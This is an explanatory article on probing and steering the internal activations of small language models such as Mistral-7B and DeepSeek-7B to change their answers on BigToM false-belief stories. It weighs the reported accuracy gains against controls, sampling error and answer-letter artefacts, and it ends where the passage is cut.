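# Steering language models along belief directions to change their false-belief answers

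## False-belief stories, activations and steering vectors

A false-belief task tests whether someone can tell what a story character believes when the character has missed a change that the reader knows about. Psychologists devised it for young children. In the classic version, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the ball being moved and still believes it is there. Psychologists call the ability behind this answer theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to other people, including beliefs one does not share.

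Researchers now also give these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model answers by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing long lists of numbers as it does so. Since 2024, researchers have looked for directions in these numbers that correspond to what a character believes. They shift the numbers along those directions while the model is answering, which they call steering, and count how many answers change. It is harder to tell whether steering helps a model keep track of beliefs or only makes it favour a different answer, and the conclusion depends a good deal on how researchers score the stories.

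### The barista and the milk

The early steering experiments took their stories from BigToM, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 5,000 items. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, and later papers repeatedly use one of its stories. In it, a customer asks Noor, a barista, for a cappuccino with oat milk, so she fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she attends to another task, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps it for almond milk. The last sentence has two versions: Noor sees the swap, or she does not. The test question is whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk.

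The pitcher holds almond milk in both versions of the story. In the true-belief version, Noor saw the swap, so she believes it holds almond milk. In the false-belief version, she missed the swap and still believes it holds oat milk. The versions differ only in the sentence about whether Noor saw the swap, so a model that gets both right has used that sentence, unless it was right by chance.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 5,000 items from a causal template with seven slots: a context, what the character wants, what she first perceives, what she therefore believes, an event that changes the world, whether she notices the event, and what she does next. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, writing one sentence per slot, and the researchers combined the sentences into 25 conditions for each filled template. In some conditions, the event doesn't affect the thing the character has a belief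 about. For example, a musician starts playing and the milk stays the same. Few other tests were in use at the time, and many came from published psychology experiments that may have been in a model's training data. Models that passed those tests often failed after trivial changes to them.

BigToM's stories resemble one another in syntax, and about 3% contain common-sense errors. The test is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 was evaluated on stories it had generated. As a check, Gandhi and colleagues had another model, Claude-2, fill 30 templates. GPT-4 scored 0.858 on those stories and 0.861 on its own, and it outscored Claude-2 on the stories Claude-2 had generated, which suggests that the circularity matters little.

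The question about Noor belongs to the forward belief task, in which the model infers what a character believes from what she saw. In probability notation, this is P(belief | percept).

Forward action asks what the character will do. Mei, a pearl diver, spots an oyster that looks likely to hold a pearl, and an octopus opens it and reveals that it is empty. If Mei notices, she will search for another oyster; if she does not, she will dive down to collect this one. Nobody asks about her belief, but the answer runs through it. Written out in full:

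P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept), summed over the possible beliefs.

In the backward belief task, the reader must infer a character's belief from her action. The story says that Mei dives down for the oyster but not whether she noticed the octopus, and the question is what she believes is in the oyster. The reader has to find a belief that would explain the dive while allowing for the different things she may have seen. Human participants found this hard. They got 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions right, and Gandhi and colleagues attribute the errors to real uncertainty about whether the character had found out what had happened.

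### True-belief, false-belief and joint accuracy

True-belief accuracy is the share of true-belief stories that a model answers correctly, and false-belief accuracy is the same share for false-belief stories. Neither is very informative alone. For example, a model that missed the swap would still say "oat milk" in the false-belief story and be marked correct. Gandhi and colleagues therefore counted success on the false-belief version only when the model also got the true-belief version right, which gives joint accuracy, the share of stories that a model answers correctly in both versions.

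The table lists four simple rules for answering alongside some measured scores on forward belief. Gandhi and colleagues tested the OpenAI models in 2023. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) measured Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and then steered it.

| Rule or model | True belief | False belief | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the actual state | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
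| Always names the state before the change | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Goes by what the character saw | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| text-davinci-003, initial belief stated | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A model that always answers according to the facts outputs "almond milk" regardless of what Noor saw. It gets every true-belief story right, every false-belief story wrong, and no story right in both versions. Mistral-7B comes close to this pattern. Joint accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two separate scores, so Mistral-7B's score of 0.33 on false beliefs limited its joint accuracy to at most 0.33.

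In the second row for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the story states the character's initial belief ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk") before anything changes. Adding that sentence raised false-belief accuracy from 0.82 to 0.98. Taken alone, this would look like an improvement, but true-belief accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.27, and joint accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. The sentence had biased the model towards the earlier state of affairs whether or not the character saw the change, and a steering vector could do the same.

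GPT-4's score of 0.97 also means that forward belief, in this form, stopped being much of a challenge for the largest models in 2023. Altered versions still mislead some models. *MuSeToM* (2026) places a carton with a bright green "Almond Milk" label near Noor, who missed the swap. GPT-4o concluded that she no longer believed her pitcher held oat milk, although a label on another carton is no evidence about what is in the pitcher. Steering experiments need a model that makes mistakes and whose internal numbers researchers can access, such as Mistral-7B, which is downloadable.

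### Activations, heads and probes

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the list for one token at one layer an activation. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

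Each layer contains attention heads, components that move information between tokens. One head might carry information from the words "does not see" to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. Each head produces its own list of numbers, shorter than the residual stream's, before the layer adds everything into the stream. Researchers can therefore look for a belief in the individual heads or in the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues examined the heads one at a time. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, chose the residual stream because it combines the heads' output with that of the rest of each layer.

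An activation is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction in that space is a fixed recipe for raising some of the numbers and lowering others. To find a direction that goes with some property, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation x and returns the probability that the property holds:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, b is a constant, and w contains one weight for each entry of x. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the right label for as many examples as possible. The probability rises fastest in the direction of w.

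For beliefs, the examples are stories with a statement attached, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." Zhu and colleagues labeled each pair twice, once for whether the protagonist, Noor, would believe the statement and once for whether an oracle, an all-knowing reader, would believe it. The two labels always agree in the true-belief story, so those stories alone can't show whether a probe has found Noor's belief or the truth. The labels differ only when Noor misses the swap. The "oat milk" statement is then true for Noor and false for the oracle, and the "almond milk" statement is the reverse. One worked example in Bortoletto and colleagues gets this backwards, with Noor missing the swap but believing that the pitcher contains almond milk.

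A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. The largest probe in Bortoletto and colleagues' study had 16,385 adjustable numbers, enough to do this. They retrained their probes on a small set of summary dimensions of the activations, which left far fewer numbers to adjust, and recovered most of the accuracy.

### Decoding a belief and using it

If a probe can correctly identify Noor's belief from an activation across many stories, the activation contains that information, but the model may not use it when answering. The model has just processed the words "does not see", and some trace of them may remain in its activations without affecting the answer. This is a possible concern with Mistral-7B, which got two thirds of the false-belief stories wrong even though Zhu and colleagues found heads from which a probe could identify the protagonist's belief well above chance.

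The worry that a model may not use the information probes find in it predates the work on beliefs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how probing studies from 2016 to 2019 catalogued a wealth of information present in models, and caution that its presence alone supports only limited conclusions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments that tried to test whether models use such information by altering their activations. In one, researchers erased grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, that probes had found. The model's performance on its original task did not necessarily fall much, even where the probe had been very accurate. *Causality ≠ Decodability* reports 2025 experiments on image models that count objects, which found mismatches in both directions. Some late-layer activations held the count in readable form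 but no longer affected the output, while some middle-layer activations could flip the output although probes found little of the count in them.

Adding a vector to an activation directly tests whether the model uses a given direction. The experimenter replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α is the steering strength, and lets the model continue its computation. If the model relies on that direction, its answer should shift, and a negative α should shift it the other way. The test has to measure the answer rather than the probe's reading, because when v equals the probe's weight vector w, the sum inside the probe becomes w·x + b + α(w·w), which increases for any positive α even if the rest of the model is unaffected.

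Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this distinction in *Decodability is Not Causality*, though only in Gemma-2-9B and for truth instead of belief. They took a probe that predicts whether the model will call a statement true or false, split the activations into thousands of finer features, and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing an equally small group that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Nearly all the flips were from "true" to "false" (86 of 90 in a sample of 800 statements). The features controlled the answers, but removing them did not improve accuracy. A belief direction could likewise control a model's answers without making them more correct.

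An intervention can also change answers for the wrong reason. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), a sound intervention must be complete, leaving none of the old information for the model to recover, and selective, leaving unrelated properties unchanged. If it isn't selective, much of its effect may come from changes to those unrelated properties.

### Two steering methods and their control

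In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced a method of the same name to make a model more truthful. They had noticed that probes on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones far more often than the model itself gave true answers. They therefore picked the attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations in the truthful direction at every step of the answer. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to beliefs.

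*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition and used it to increase or reduce behaviours such as sycophancy. The steering vector is the average difference between residual-stream activations on paired prompts that show opposite behaviour, so the method needs no probes or search through the attention heads. Bortoletto and colleagues applied it to false-belief stories. A version in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a pair from a story about Noor, with "oat milk" as the positive ending and "almond milk" as the negative one.

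A large enough intervention in any direction may change what a model writes, so both kinds of experiment need a control that applies the same intervention in the same place with a random vector. In Li and colleagues' test, a score combining truthfulness and informativeness was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights, and 42.3% with the direction from the average false answer to the average true one. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same control on beliefs, Mistral-7B's joint accuracy on forward belief went from 0.31 to 0.32.

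The random-direction control rules out the simplest explanation, that any disturbance would have had the same effect. It is a fairly weak test, because in a space of many dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any direction the model might use. Li and colleagues' figures also suggest that the random direction disturbs the model very little. Their measure of the change in next-token predictions was 0.02 for the random direction and 0.27 for the best one. A stronger control would be a direction that affects the model's predictions but has nothing to do with belief, such as one that favours whichever state the story mentions first.

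## Steering attention heads along probe directions

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes to read story characters' beliefs from two chat models, then steered the models along the directions the probes found. With the most effective direction, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered twice as many false-belief questions correctly as before. DeepSeek-7B-Chat also improved a good deal on false beliefs, but got worse on true beliefs, and its joint accuracy barely changed.

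The result dates from 2024 and comes from two models that were small even then, with about seven billion weights each. Larger models now have less trouble with BigToM. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) lists unaided scores between 0.79 and 0.95 for three newer open models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B. Steering might affect stronger models differently.

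### Probing for Noor's belief and for the facts

Zhu and colleagues gave the model each story with its attached statement, without a question or any instructions. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, by which point the model had processed both the story and the statement. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For every head, they trained one probe on the oracle's labels and another on the protagonist's. None of the stories came from the set they later used to test steering.

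Probes recovered the oracle's labels easily. The best head, in layer 14, reached 97.8% accuracy on held-out stories, and many other heads in the middle layers came close. The protagonist's labels were much harder to recover, and most heads did no better than chance. This is expected if a head carries only the facts, since its probe would label Noor's belief correctly when she sees the swap but incorrectly when she misses it. The best head for the protagonist's labels, in layer 10, reached 78.3%. It scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories, so its probe can't have been using only the facts.

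In their main text, Zhu and colleagues report that the best protagonist heads score over 80%. The 78.3% average over 100 random splits of the stories into training and validation sets is probably more reliable. Its 95% confidence interval is narrow (77.4% to 79.2%), but it only measures how much the score varies between splits of the same stories. The score could change more on new stories.

A four-class probe had to get both labels right at once. Each combination of story and statement falls into a different class:

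| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "The pitcher contains almond milk" | True for Noor, true for the oracle | False for Noor, true for the oracle |
| "The pitcher contains oat milk" | False for Noor, false for the oracle | True for Noor, false for the oracle |

The probe computes one weighted sum per class and converts the four sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

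p = softmax(xW + b)

Here x is the head's activation, b holds one constant per class, and W has one column of weights per class. The column for "true for Noor, false for the oracle" is the joint-belief direction, which Zhu and colleagues write as +TpFo.

The best head for this probe, in layer 12, classified 79.0% of the examples correctly. Random guessing would get 25%, but 50% is a fairer baseline, because a probe with access to the facts but no information about Noor could narrow the four classes to two and guess between them. A head that combined the best oracle score with the best protagonist score would get about 77% (0.978 × 0.783) if the two kinds of error were independent. So the four-class probe didn't uncover much new information about Noor's belief, but it did show that a single head can carry both labels, so one vector in that head can target the combination.

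Small neural-network probes with a hidden layer of 256 units scored higher overall than the linear probes. Some heads may therefore hold information about beliefs that no single direction captures, and steering along one direction would miss it. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues later probed models of many sizes in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, using control tasks to rule out confounds. They concluded that the belief representations were more than by-products of spurious correlations.

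Zhu and colleagues also checked which words the joint-belief direction depends on. They projected a head's activation onto the direction and computed the gradient for each token of the story, which measures how strongly the projection would respond to a small change in that token. The tokens with the largest gradients described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A reader would need the same words to work out the belief. The gradients show only that the projection is sensitive to these words, and the head could still combine them badly.

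### A constant vector in sixteen heads

For the steering itself, Zhu and colleagues took over inference-time intervention from Li and colleagues. In layer l, the method changes the attention step to:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕxₗ) + ασₕθₕ)

The sum runs over the layer's heads, and everything except the last term is the ordinary computation. (The formula omits the layer's other main component.)

- xₗ is the residual stream as it enters the layer.
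- Pₕ maps the stream into the smaller space in which head h works.
- Attₕ is the step in which the head collects information from other tokens.
- Qₕ maps the head's output back to the full width of the stream.
- θₕ is the steering direction for head h. It is zero for every head that the researchers leave alone.
- σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θₕ, that is, how far they typically stray from their average. It has nothing to do with the σ in the formula for a probe.
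- α is the steering strength.

Because the shift is scaled by σₕ, α is measured in standard deviations. An α of 1 moves a head's activation by about as much as it normally varies from one example to the next. The values that work in practice can be much larger. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers along probe weights, their best α was 15, which pushes the activations far outside their usual range.

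Li and colleagues had no theory to predict the best steering strength or number of heads, so they tried many combinations, as did Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy and chose the top 16, which gave the steadiest results for Mistral-7B. Steering only a few heads is meant to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. It also worked better in the truthfulness experiment, where Li and colleagues reached 42.3% on their combined score with selected heads and 35.4% with all heads.

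Zhu and colleagues do not state which α they used for their main scores or which stories they used for the search. If they searched on the test stories, the best setting would be partly fitted to those stories, and the scores would be somewhat too high.

The term ασₕθₕ does not depend on the input. Li and colleagues point out that the intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer, which could be built into the model's weights. The added vector is therefore the same whether Noor sees the swap or misses it. If a steered model still answers the two versions differently, the difference must come from how the model processes the sentence about what she saw.

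The text used for probing also differs from the text used for testing, so a direction may not mean the same thing in both. The probes were trained on activations taken right after a statement. During the test, the model gets a story, a question and two lettered options, and the vector is added at every token of its answer.

Zhu and colleagues compared four choices of θ:

- **Random:** a random vector, placed in the heads where the four-class probe did best.
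- **+ protagonist:** the weights of the protagonist probe, which raise the predicted probability that a statement is true for Noor.
- **− oracle:** the weights of the oracle probe with the sign reversed, which lower the predicted probability that a statement is true in fact.
- **Joint-belief (+TpFo):** the four-class probe's weights for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle".

### Forward belief, direction by direction

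These are the scores on the forward belief task.

| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B, + protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, − oracle | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B, joint-belief | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
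| DeepSeek-7B, random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, + protagonist | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-7B, − oracle | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint-belief | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering Mistral-7B along the joint-belief direction doubled its false-belief accuracy from 0.33 to 0.66, while its true-belief accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Joint accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.58, slightly above unsteered GPT-3.5 (0.53) and below text-davinci-003 (0.65). Mistral-7B kept most of its correct true-belief answers, so it had not simply switched to naming the earlier state every time, which would have made all of those answers wrong.

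DeepSeek-7B started closer to guessing than Mistral-7B. The joint-belief direction raised its false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered its true-belief accuracy from 0.73 to 0.63, and joint accuracy barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. The random vector reached 0.40, and the highest joint accuracy, 0.44, came from − oracle. Zhu and colleagues write that the joint-belief direction improves the models' theory-of-mind reasoning overall. On forward belief, false-belief accuracy rose for both models, but the joint scores support this claim only for Mistral-7B.

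Small differences in the table mean very little, because Zhu and colleagues tested only 100 stories in each version. DeepSeek-7B's gain in joint accuracy amounts to one story. The standard error of a share p measured on n stories is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.05 for 100 stories unless p is close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.58 therefore has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The stories also share a template, so they probably provide less evidence about false-belief stories in general than 100 unrelated stories would.

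The comparison before and after steering is more precise than these margins suggest, since each model answered the same stories both times. Zhu and colleagues list every answer that changed between right and wrong under steering along the joint-belief direction. For Mistral-7B, 33 false-belief answers became right and none became wrong, while 10 true-belief answers became wrong and none became right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten true-belief changes would go the same way about once in 500 trials, so even this smaller effect is unlikely to be chance. For DeepSeek-7B, 32 false-belief answers became right and 5 became wrong, which is also far beyond chance. On true beliefs, 16 became wrong and 6 became right, and a split at least that uneven would come up by chance about one time in twenty.

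Sampling error on these stories does not measure how the effect varies between models, and the effect does not appear in every model. When Bortoletto and colleagues ran inference-time intervention on Llama-2-7b, its forward belief scores stayed at 44%.

### Why the protagonist direction alone did nothing

Steering Mistral-7B along + protagonist moved no forward belief score by more than three points and slightly lowered false-belief accuracy, even though this direction might seem the best choice for a test of what the protagonist believes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the facts may be so much stronger that it drowns out the extra signal about the protagonist. To investigate, they steered against the oracle direction. Mistral-7B's false-belief accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.49, as expected under their explanation, but DeepSeek-7B's did not rise (0.47 before and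 0.46 after).

The labels suggest a simpler explanation that doesn't require one signal to overpower another. The statement that is true for Noor is "almond milk" when she sees the swap and "oat milk" when she misses it. Across the two versions of the story, "true for Noor" matches the earlier state and the actual state equally often, so a fixed push in that direction should not favour either answer. The statement that is false for the oracle is "oat milk" in both versions, and the joint-belief class also contains only "oat milk" statements. The two directions that moved Mistral-7B's answers are therefore the two whose labels match the earlier state, which is also the correct answer in every false-belief story.

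The location of the intervention could also matter. Zhu and colleagues chose heads by probe accuracy, and the ten best heads were all in layer 10 for the protagonist probe, in layers 13 to 15 for the oracle probe, and in layers 12 to 16 for the four-class probe. Changing the direction therefore also changed where they intervened. They added the random vector to the four-class heads, so it is a proper control for the joint-belief direction but a weaker one for the protagonist and oracle directions. Adding the protagonist direction to the four-class heads would help separate the effect of direction from the effect of location.

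Either explanation makes it harder to draw conclusions from the probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the accuracy of both sets of probes to mean that the model keeps the two perspectives apart. Their accuracy shows that both perspectives can be read from the activations. But steering along the direction that represents only the protagonist's perspective had no visible effect on the answers, so the steering results give no direct evidence that the model uses it to answer.

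### Forward action and backward belief

Zhu and colleagues trained new probes for each of the other two BigToM tasks. For forward action, which asks what the character will do next, they trained on stories paired with a statement about an action. For backward belief, which asks for the belief behind an action, they added the character's action to each story and paired it with a statement about a belief. For each task, they then steered along the directions from that task's probes. The tables leave out + protagonist, which again stayed within two points of the unsteered score in every case.

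| Forward action | True belief | False belief | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, − oracle | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, joint-belief | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-7B, − oracle | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
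| DeepSeek-7B, joint-belief | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

| Backward belief | True belief | False belief | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B, − oracle | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B, joint-belief | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
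| DeepSeek-7B, − oracle | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint-belief | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Steering along the joint-belief direction raised false-belief accuracy in all four cases, by 11 to 22 points. On forward action, it reduced true-belief accuracy only slightly. DeepSeek-7B gained 12 points on false beliefs and lost 2 on true beliefs, so its joint accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.39, its best result on any of the three tasks. Mistral-7B's joint accuracy rose by 5 points, which is about one standard error if the researchers used 100 stories here as well.

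Backward belief on Mistral-7B is harder to interpret. Steering raised joint accuracy from 0.16 to 0.41, nearly as large a gain as on forward belief, but lowered true-belief accuracy by 30 points. The share of stories in which the model got neither version right rose from 3% to 36%, and was 39% with − oracle. This share is calculated as one minus the true-belief score, minus the false-belief score, plus the joint score.

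A shift towards naming the earlier state would not produce this result, since a model that always names the earlier state gets exactly one version of each story right. Something else must have gone wrong in about a third of the stories. The grader may have failed to recognise many of the answers, or steering may have pushed Mistral-7B towards one option letter regardless of its content. Both problems occur in the answers that Zhu and colleagues published for forward belief.

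They also used the forward belief directions on other tasks and another set of stories. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the method to models that take video as input.

### Raising the strength

Zhu and colleagues varied the steering strength α on Mistral-7B's forward belief questions. As they increased α along the joint-belief direction, false-belief accuracy kept rising and true-belief accuracy fell slightly. This trend is better evidence than a single good setting, because one setting out of many could look good by chance.

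The number of invalid answers also rose. An answer is invalid if the automatic grader cannot recognise it, for example because it expresses uncertainty or does not follow the required format. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the true-belief loss to such answers, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.85 overstates how much more often Mistral-7B named the wrong belief. Li and colleagues had found a similar limit when steering for truthfulness. Their combined score rose with α up to a point and then fell, and the model output "I have no comment" more often as α increased.

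Accuracy changes only when the model switches from one option to the other. To detect smaller effects, Zhu and colleagues tracked the next-token probabilities on a false-belief question as they varied α. The probabilities shifted with the strength of the steering until the preferred option changed. Weak steering will change the model's answer on a story where it was nearly undecided, but where it was confident, the answer may stay the same even if the probabilities shift a lot. Gains in accuracy therefore depend partly on how many stories the model was nearly undecided about before steering. There may have been many such stories for DeepSeek-7B, whose accuracy on false beliefs was close to chance.

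### The answers before and after

The published answers illustrate what the scores measure. In one false-belief story, a potter named Fatima has left her kiln off overnight to cool, and a power surge turns it on without her noticing. Without steering, Mistral-7B attributed knowledge of the kiln's actual state to her, answering that she believes the kiln is unexpectedly hot. When steered along the joint-belief direction, it answered that she believes the kiln is off and cool, which is her actual belief.

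In another of the 33 gains, steering changed only the letter of the answer. In the story, a fox steals the eggs from Carlos's chicken coop, and he does not see it. Option a) is that Carlos believes the fox has stolen the eggs, and option b) is that he believes the nest contains eggs. Before steering, Mistral-7B wrote "a) Carlos believes the nest contains eggs." This was the right belief with the wrong letter, and the grader marked it wrong. After steering, the model wrote the same sentence with the letter b).

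Thirteen of the 33 gains are like this one, with the correct belief already written out in the unsteered answer. Steering made the letter match that belief. If the grader had scored the words instead of the letter, these thirteen stories would have counted as correct from the start, leaving 20 gains. In another three, the unsteered model wrote that the character did not know what had happened (Naledi, an astronomer, "is unaware that the telescope has shifted") but chose the wrong option's letter.

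The ten losses on true beliefs are similarly mixed. In seven, the steered model picked the wrong option. In the other three, it wrote the right letter followed by irrelevant text, which the grader counted as wrong. One of these three is Noor's story, in the version where she sees the swap. Mistral-7B correctly chose option a), almond milk, without steering, but with steering it wrote the letter "a" and then began to comment on the question.

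Some of those wrong answers include a qualification that makes them true of an earlier moment in the story. Farhan, a street vendor, pours hot sauce on a wrap, believing it is garlic sauce, and then notices his mistake. The steered model answered that he believes it is garlic sauce, but added "At the time of pouring". In another story, Hiro watches the wind snap branches off his bonsai, and the model answered that he believes the tree is overgrown, "initially". About a third of the newly correct false-belief answers have a similar qualification, such as "before the power outage". Those answers are still correct because the character's belief never changed. The steered model may sometimes have been answering a question about what the character believed at the beginning.

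Mistral-7B's gains do not come from a preference for one letter, since the correct option was a) in 18 of the 33 stories and b) in the other 15. For DeepSeek-7B, however, 56 of the 59 answers that changed between right and wrong across both versions of the stories went from b) to a). The earlier state played some part, since it was option a) in 45 of those 56. In the other 11, option a) was the actual state, so the model moved towards the actual state, which is the opposite of what the joint-belief direction is meant to do.

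In Noor's story, one of the 11, unsteered DeepSeek-7B answered that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, even though she has seen the swap. Steering along the joint-belief direction changed the answer to almond milk, which is correct, although that direction should have pushed the model towards oat milk. Almond milk was also option a), and asking every question again with the options reversed would have separated the effect of the letter from the effect of the belief.

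## Steering with contrastive vectors

Contrastive activation addition finds a direction by comparing a model's activations on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, so it doesn't need the trained classifier that inference-time intervention uses. Bortoletto and colleagues used it on BigToM and report gains of up to 56 points of joint accuracy, much larger than they got from probe directions. Some of the larger models' gains are hard to dismiss, but a preference for one option letter could produce nearly all of the smaller models' joint scores.

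### From paired endings to a vector

The method grew out of a simpler one that used a single pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes using the difference between the activations for two opposite prompts, such as "love" and "hate", as a steering vector. With only one pair, the vector also includes any other differences between the prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over many pairs, so that accidental differences mostly cancel.

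For false-belief stories, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take a story p and give it two endings, a positive one, c⁺, and a negative one, c⁻.
2. Run the model on the story with each ending and record the residual stream at layer l.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first.
4. Repeat this for every story in the set D and average the differences.
5. While the model answers a new question, add α times the average to the residual stream at layer l.

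In symbols, the vector is

vₗ = (1/|D|) Σ [aₗ(p, c⁺) − aₗ(p, c⁻)]

where aₗ is the activation at layer l. Steering adds αvₗ at every token after the prompt. An α of 1 moves the activation by the average gap between the negative and the positive endings. In inference-time intervention α counts standard deviations, so an α of 2 here and an α of 20 there say nothing about which method pushes harder.

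### A worked example

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and that three invented stories give these values:

| Story | Positive ending | Negative ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (4, 4) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (10, 8) | (8, 8) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is v = (2, 0). The ending affects only the first number, so the vector changes only the first number.

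A probe is trained without the pairing, so it has to separate all the positive endings from all the negative ones. The first number alone can't separate them, because it is 8 for the negative ending of story 3 and 2 for the positive ending of story 1. The first number minus the second can, because it is 2 for every positive ending and 0 for every negative one. The probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups therefore has the weights w = (1, −1), with b = −1, and w points 45 degrees away from v.

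Adding either v or w to the activation for story 2's negative ending, (4, 4), makes the probe label it positive. Adding v gives (6, 4), the activation for that story's positive ending. Adding w gives (5, 3), which the probe labels positive because 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, but it also lowers the second number, which the ending never affects. The probe uses that number to correct for differences between stories, which helps it classify the activation. Changing the number during steering could disturb whatever else the model uses it for.

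A weakness of the average is that it includes anything that consistently differs between the endings. We can add a third number to the example, which is 3 when the ending is labeled a) and −3 when it is labeled b). If the positive ending is always a), the vector becomes (2, 0, 6) and mostly represents the letter. If it is a) in two stories out of three, the vector is (2, 0, 2), which represents the letter as much as the belief. The letter cancels out only if the positive ending is a) in exactly half the stories. Panickssery and colleagues used a multiple-choice format in which the paired prompts differ by a single token. This makes the pairs very similar, but whoever builds them still has to balance the letters.

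### Which ending is the positive one?

Bortoletto and colleagues describe pairs in which the prompt is the story, the positive ending "could be the true belief", and the negative ending the false belief. They don't specify whether "true" means true in fact or true for the protagonist, and what the vector should do depends on which they mean.

- If the positive ending matches the facts, it is "almond milk" in both versions of Noor's story. The vector would then push the model towards the actual state and should lower false-belief accuracy.
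- If every pair comes from a false-belief story and the positive ending is what Noor believes, it is always "oat milk". The vector would push towards the earlier state and should lower true-belief accuracy.
- If the pairs come from both versions and the positive ending is always what Noor believes, "oat milk" is positive in one version and negative in the other. The two kinds of milk cancel. What remains is whatever separates an ending that fits Noor's view from one that doesn't, or perhaps just a right answer from a wrong one.

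Only the third kind of vector should raise both scores. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret their vectors as the direction for taking another agent's perspective, and finding that direction would also require pairs of this kind. But a direction for "this answer is right" would do equally well on BigToM, and it would also help with questions unrelated to beliefs.

### Twelve models, three tasks

Bortoletto and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using both a base model (trained only to predict the next token) and a chat model at each size. They also tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, one of them tuned to follow instructions. They chose Pythia partly to rule out that a model had seen the test during training, since its training data are public.

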